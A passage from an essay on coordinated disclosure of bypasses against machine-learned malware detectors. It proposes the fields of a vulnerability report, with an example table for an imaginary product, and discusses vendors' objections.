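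Skylight's research would not have triggered the duty. The preamble excludes vulnerabilities found in good-faith testing, and there was no evidence that attackers had used the bypass. The duty also begins only when the manufacturer learns that a vulnerability is being exploited, which may never happen if the detector records the malware as harmless.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission has treated the lack of an adequate process for handling vulnerability reports as an unfair business practice. Dempsey and Grotto cite its complaints against TRENDnet and the phone maker HTC. A detector vendor that ignored reports of an easy bypass might face a similar complaint, although neither of these concerned AI. A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of those flaws.

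### A model report for a learned detector

A report on a detector bypass should let the vendor reproduce the result and let customers judge how much it affects them. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes 15 fields for a record of an AI vulnerability, including the root cause, the mitigation and the current status. Together with FLARE-AI and the template from Cattell and colleagues, these fields cover much of what a report needs. The table below shows a completed report for an imaginary product.

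| Item | Example entry | In existing forms? |
|---|---|---|
| Component | File classifier on the device, software version 7.2, with cloud lookup and behaviour monitor off | Partly. FLARE-AI and Fazelnia and colleagues record the system and version |
| Model date | 3 March 2026 | Partly. Fazelnia and colleagues give a release date in their example |
| Attacker access | Could scan files without limit and see verdicts but not scores | Yes, in FLARE-AI and in Fazelnia and colleagues |
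| Sample set | 1,000 malicious files, of which the detector caught 920 before modification | Yes. Cattell and colleagues require samples, and FLARE-AI accepts files |
| Bypass rate | 644 of 920, or 70% | No separate field, though FLARE-AI allows statistical measures |
| False positives | 90 of 100,000 harmless files | No. Cattell and colleagues put the vendor's stated rate in the model card |
| Transfer to other products | The same files bypassed product B at a rate of 31% and product C at 2% | Partly. FLARE-AI can list several affected systems |
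| Retest result | On the model of 20 April, 18 of the 920 old samples and 322 of 920 new ones got through, with 140 false positives | Partly. Fazelnia and colleagues record whether the vendor has patched the flaw, and Cattell and colleagues propose regular retests |

The retest in this example shows why one result isn't enough to judge a repair. The update stopped 98% of the original samples, but when the researcher searched for new modifications using the updated detector, 35% still got through. The update had halved the bypass rate and increased false alarms by more than half. A record with only a "patched" status would omit these results.

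The counts matter as much as the percentages because they affect the margin of error. With 920 files, the 70% has a margin of about three percentage points, assuming the files are a fair sample of the malware in question. With 20 files, the margin would be about 20 points. The researcher should also check that the modified files still work, and count broken ones as failed bypasses.

The report would also state whether a test with every layer active gave the same result. In the example, the cloud lookup and behaviour monitor were off, so the 70% applies only to the file classifier. Tests on other products should use private copies where possible, because VirusTotal shares the files people submit to it.

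Longpre and colleagues found that reporters want short forms and recipients want detailed ones. A sensible compromise would require reporters to state the component, the attacker's access, the samples and the bypass rate, which a researcher who has found a bypass should already have. The vendor could supply the model date and the false-positive rate. A coordinator would often be best placed to test other products.

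### What vendors might object to

Vendors may worry that competitors will use a published bypass rate in advertisements, even though rates from different tests are seldom comparable. The concern is reasonable, and publishing the sample set and how much access the attacker had with the rate would only partly address it. Coordinators could also refuse to rank products unless a tester used the same files and limits for all of them.

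A vendor could also object that its model will have changed by the time anyone reads the report, so the report should include the model date and a retest. Without them, customers can't tell whether the result still applies. Fazelnia and colleagues suggest reassessing severity scores whenever a model's behaviour changes significantly, but they acknowledge the cost of constant monitoring. Retesting after major updates would be cheaper and would catch many of the same changes.

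Some vendors will fear a flood of reports about individual missed files. The form could prevent this by accepting only repeatable methods, shown to work on a minimum number of samples that the detector caught before they were modified. Reports of individual misses would still go to customer support.

The hardest objection to answer is that details about which features an attacker exploited, or how the vendor reduced their influence, could help someone find the next bypass. Those details can stay in a private version of the report, shared between the vendor and coordinator. The model date, bypass rate and false-positive rate are much less useful to an attacker, and customers need them to decide whether to add another layer of protection.
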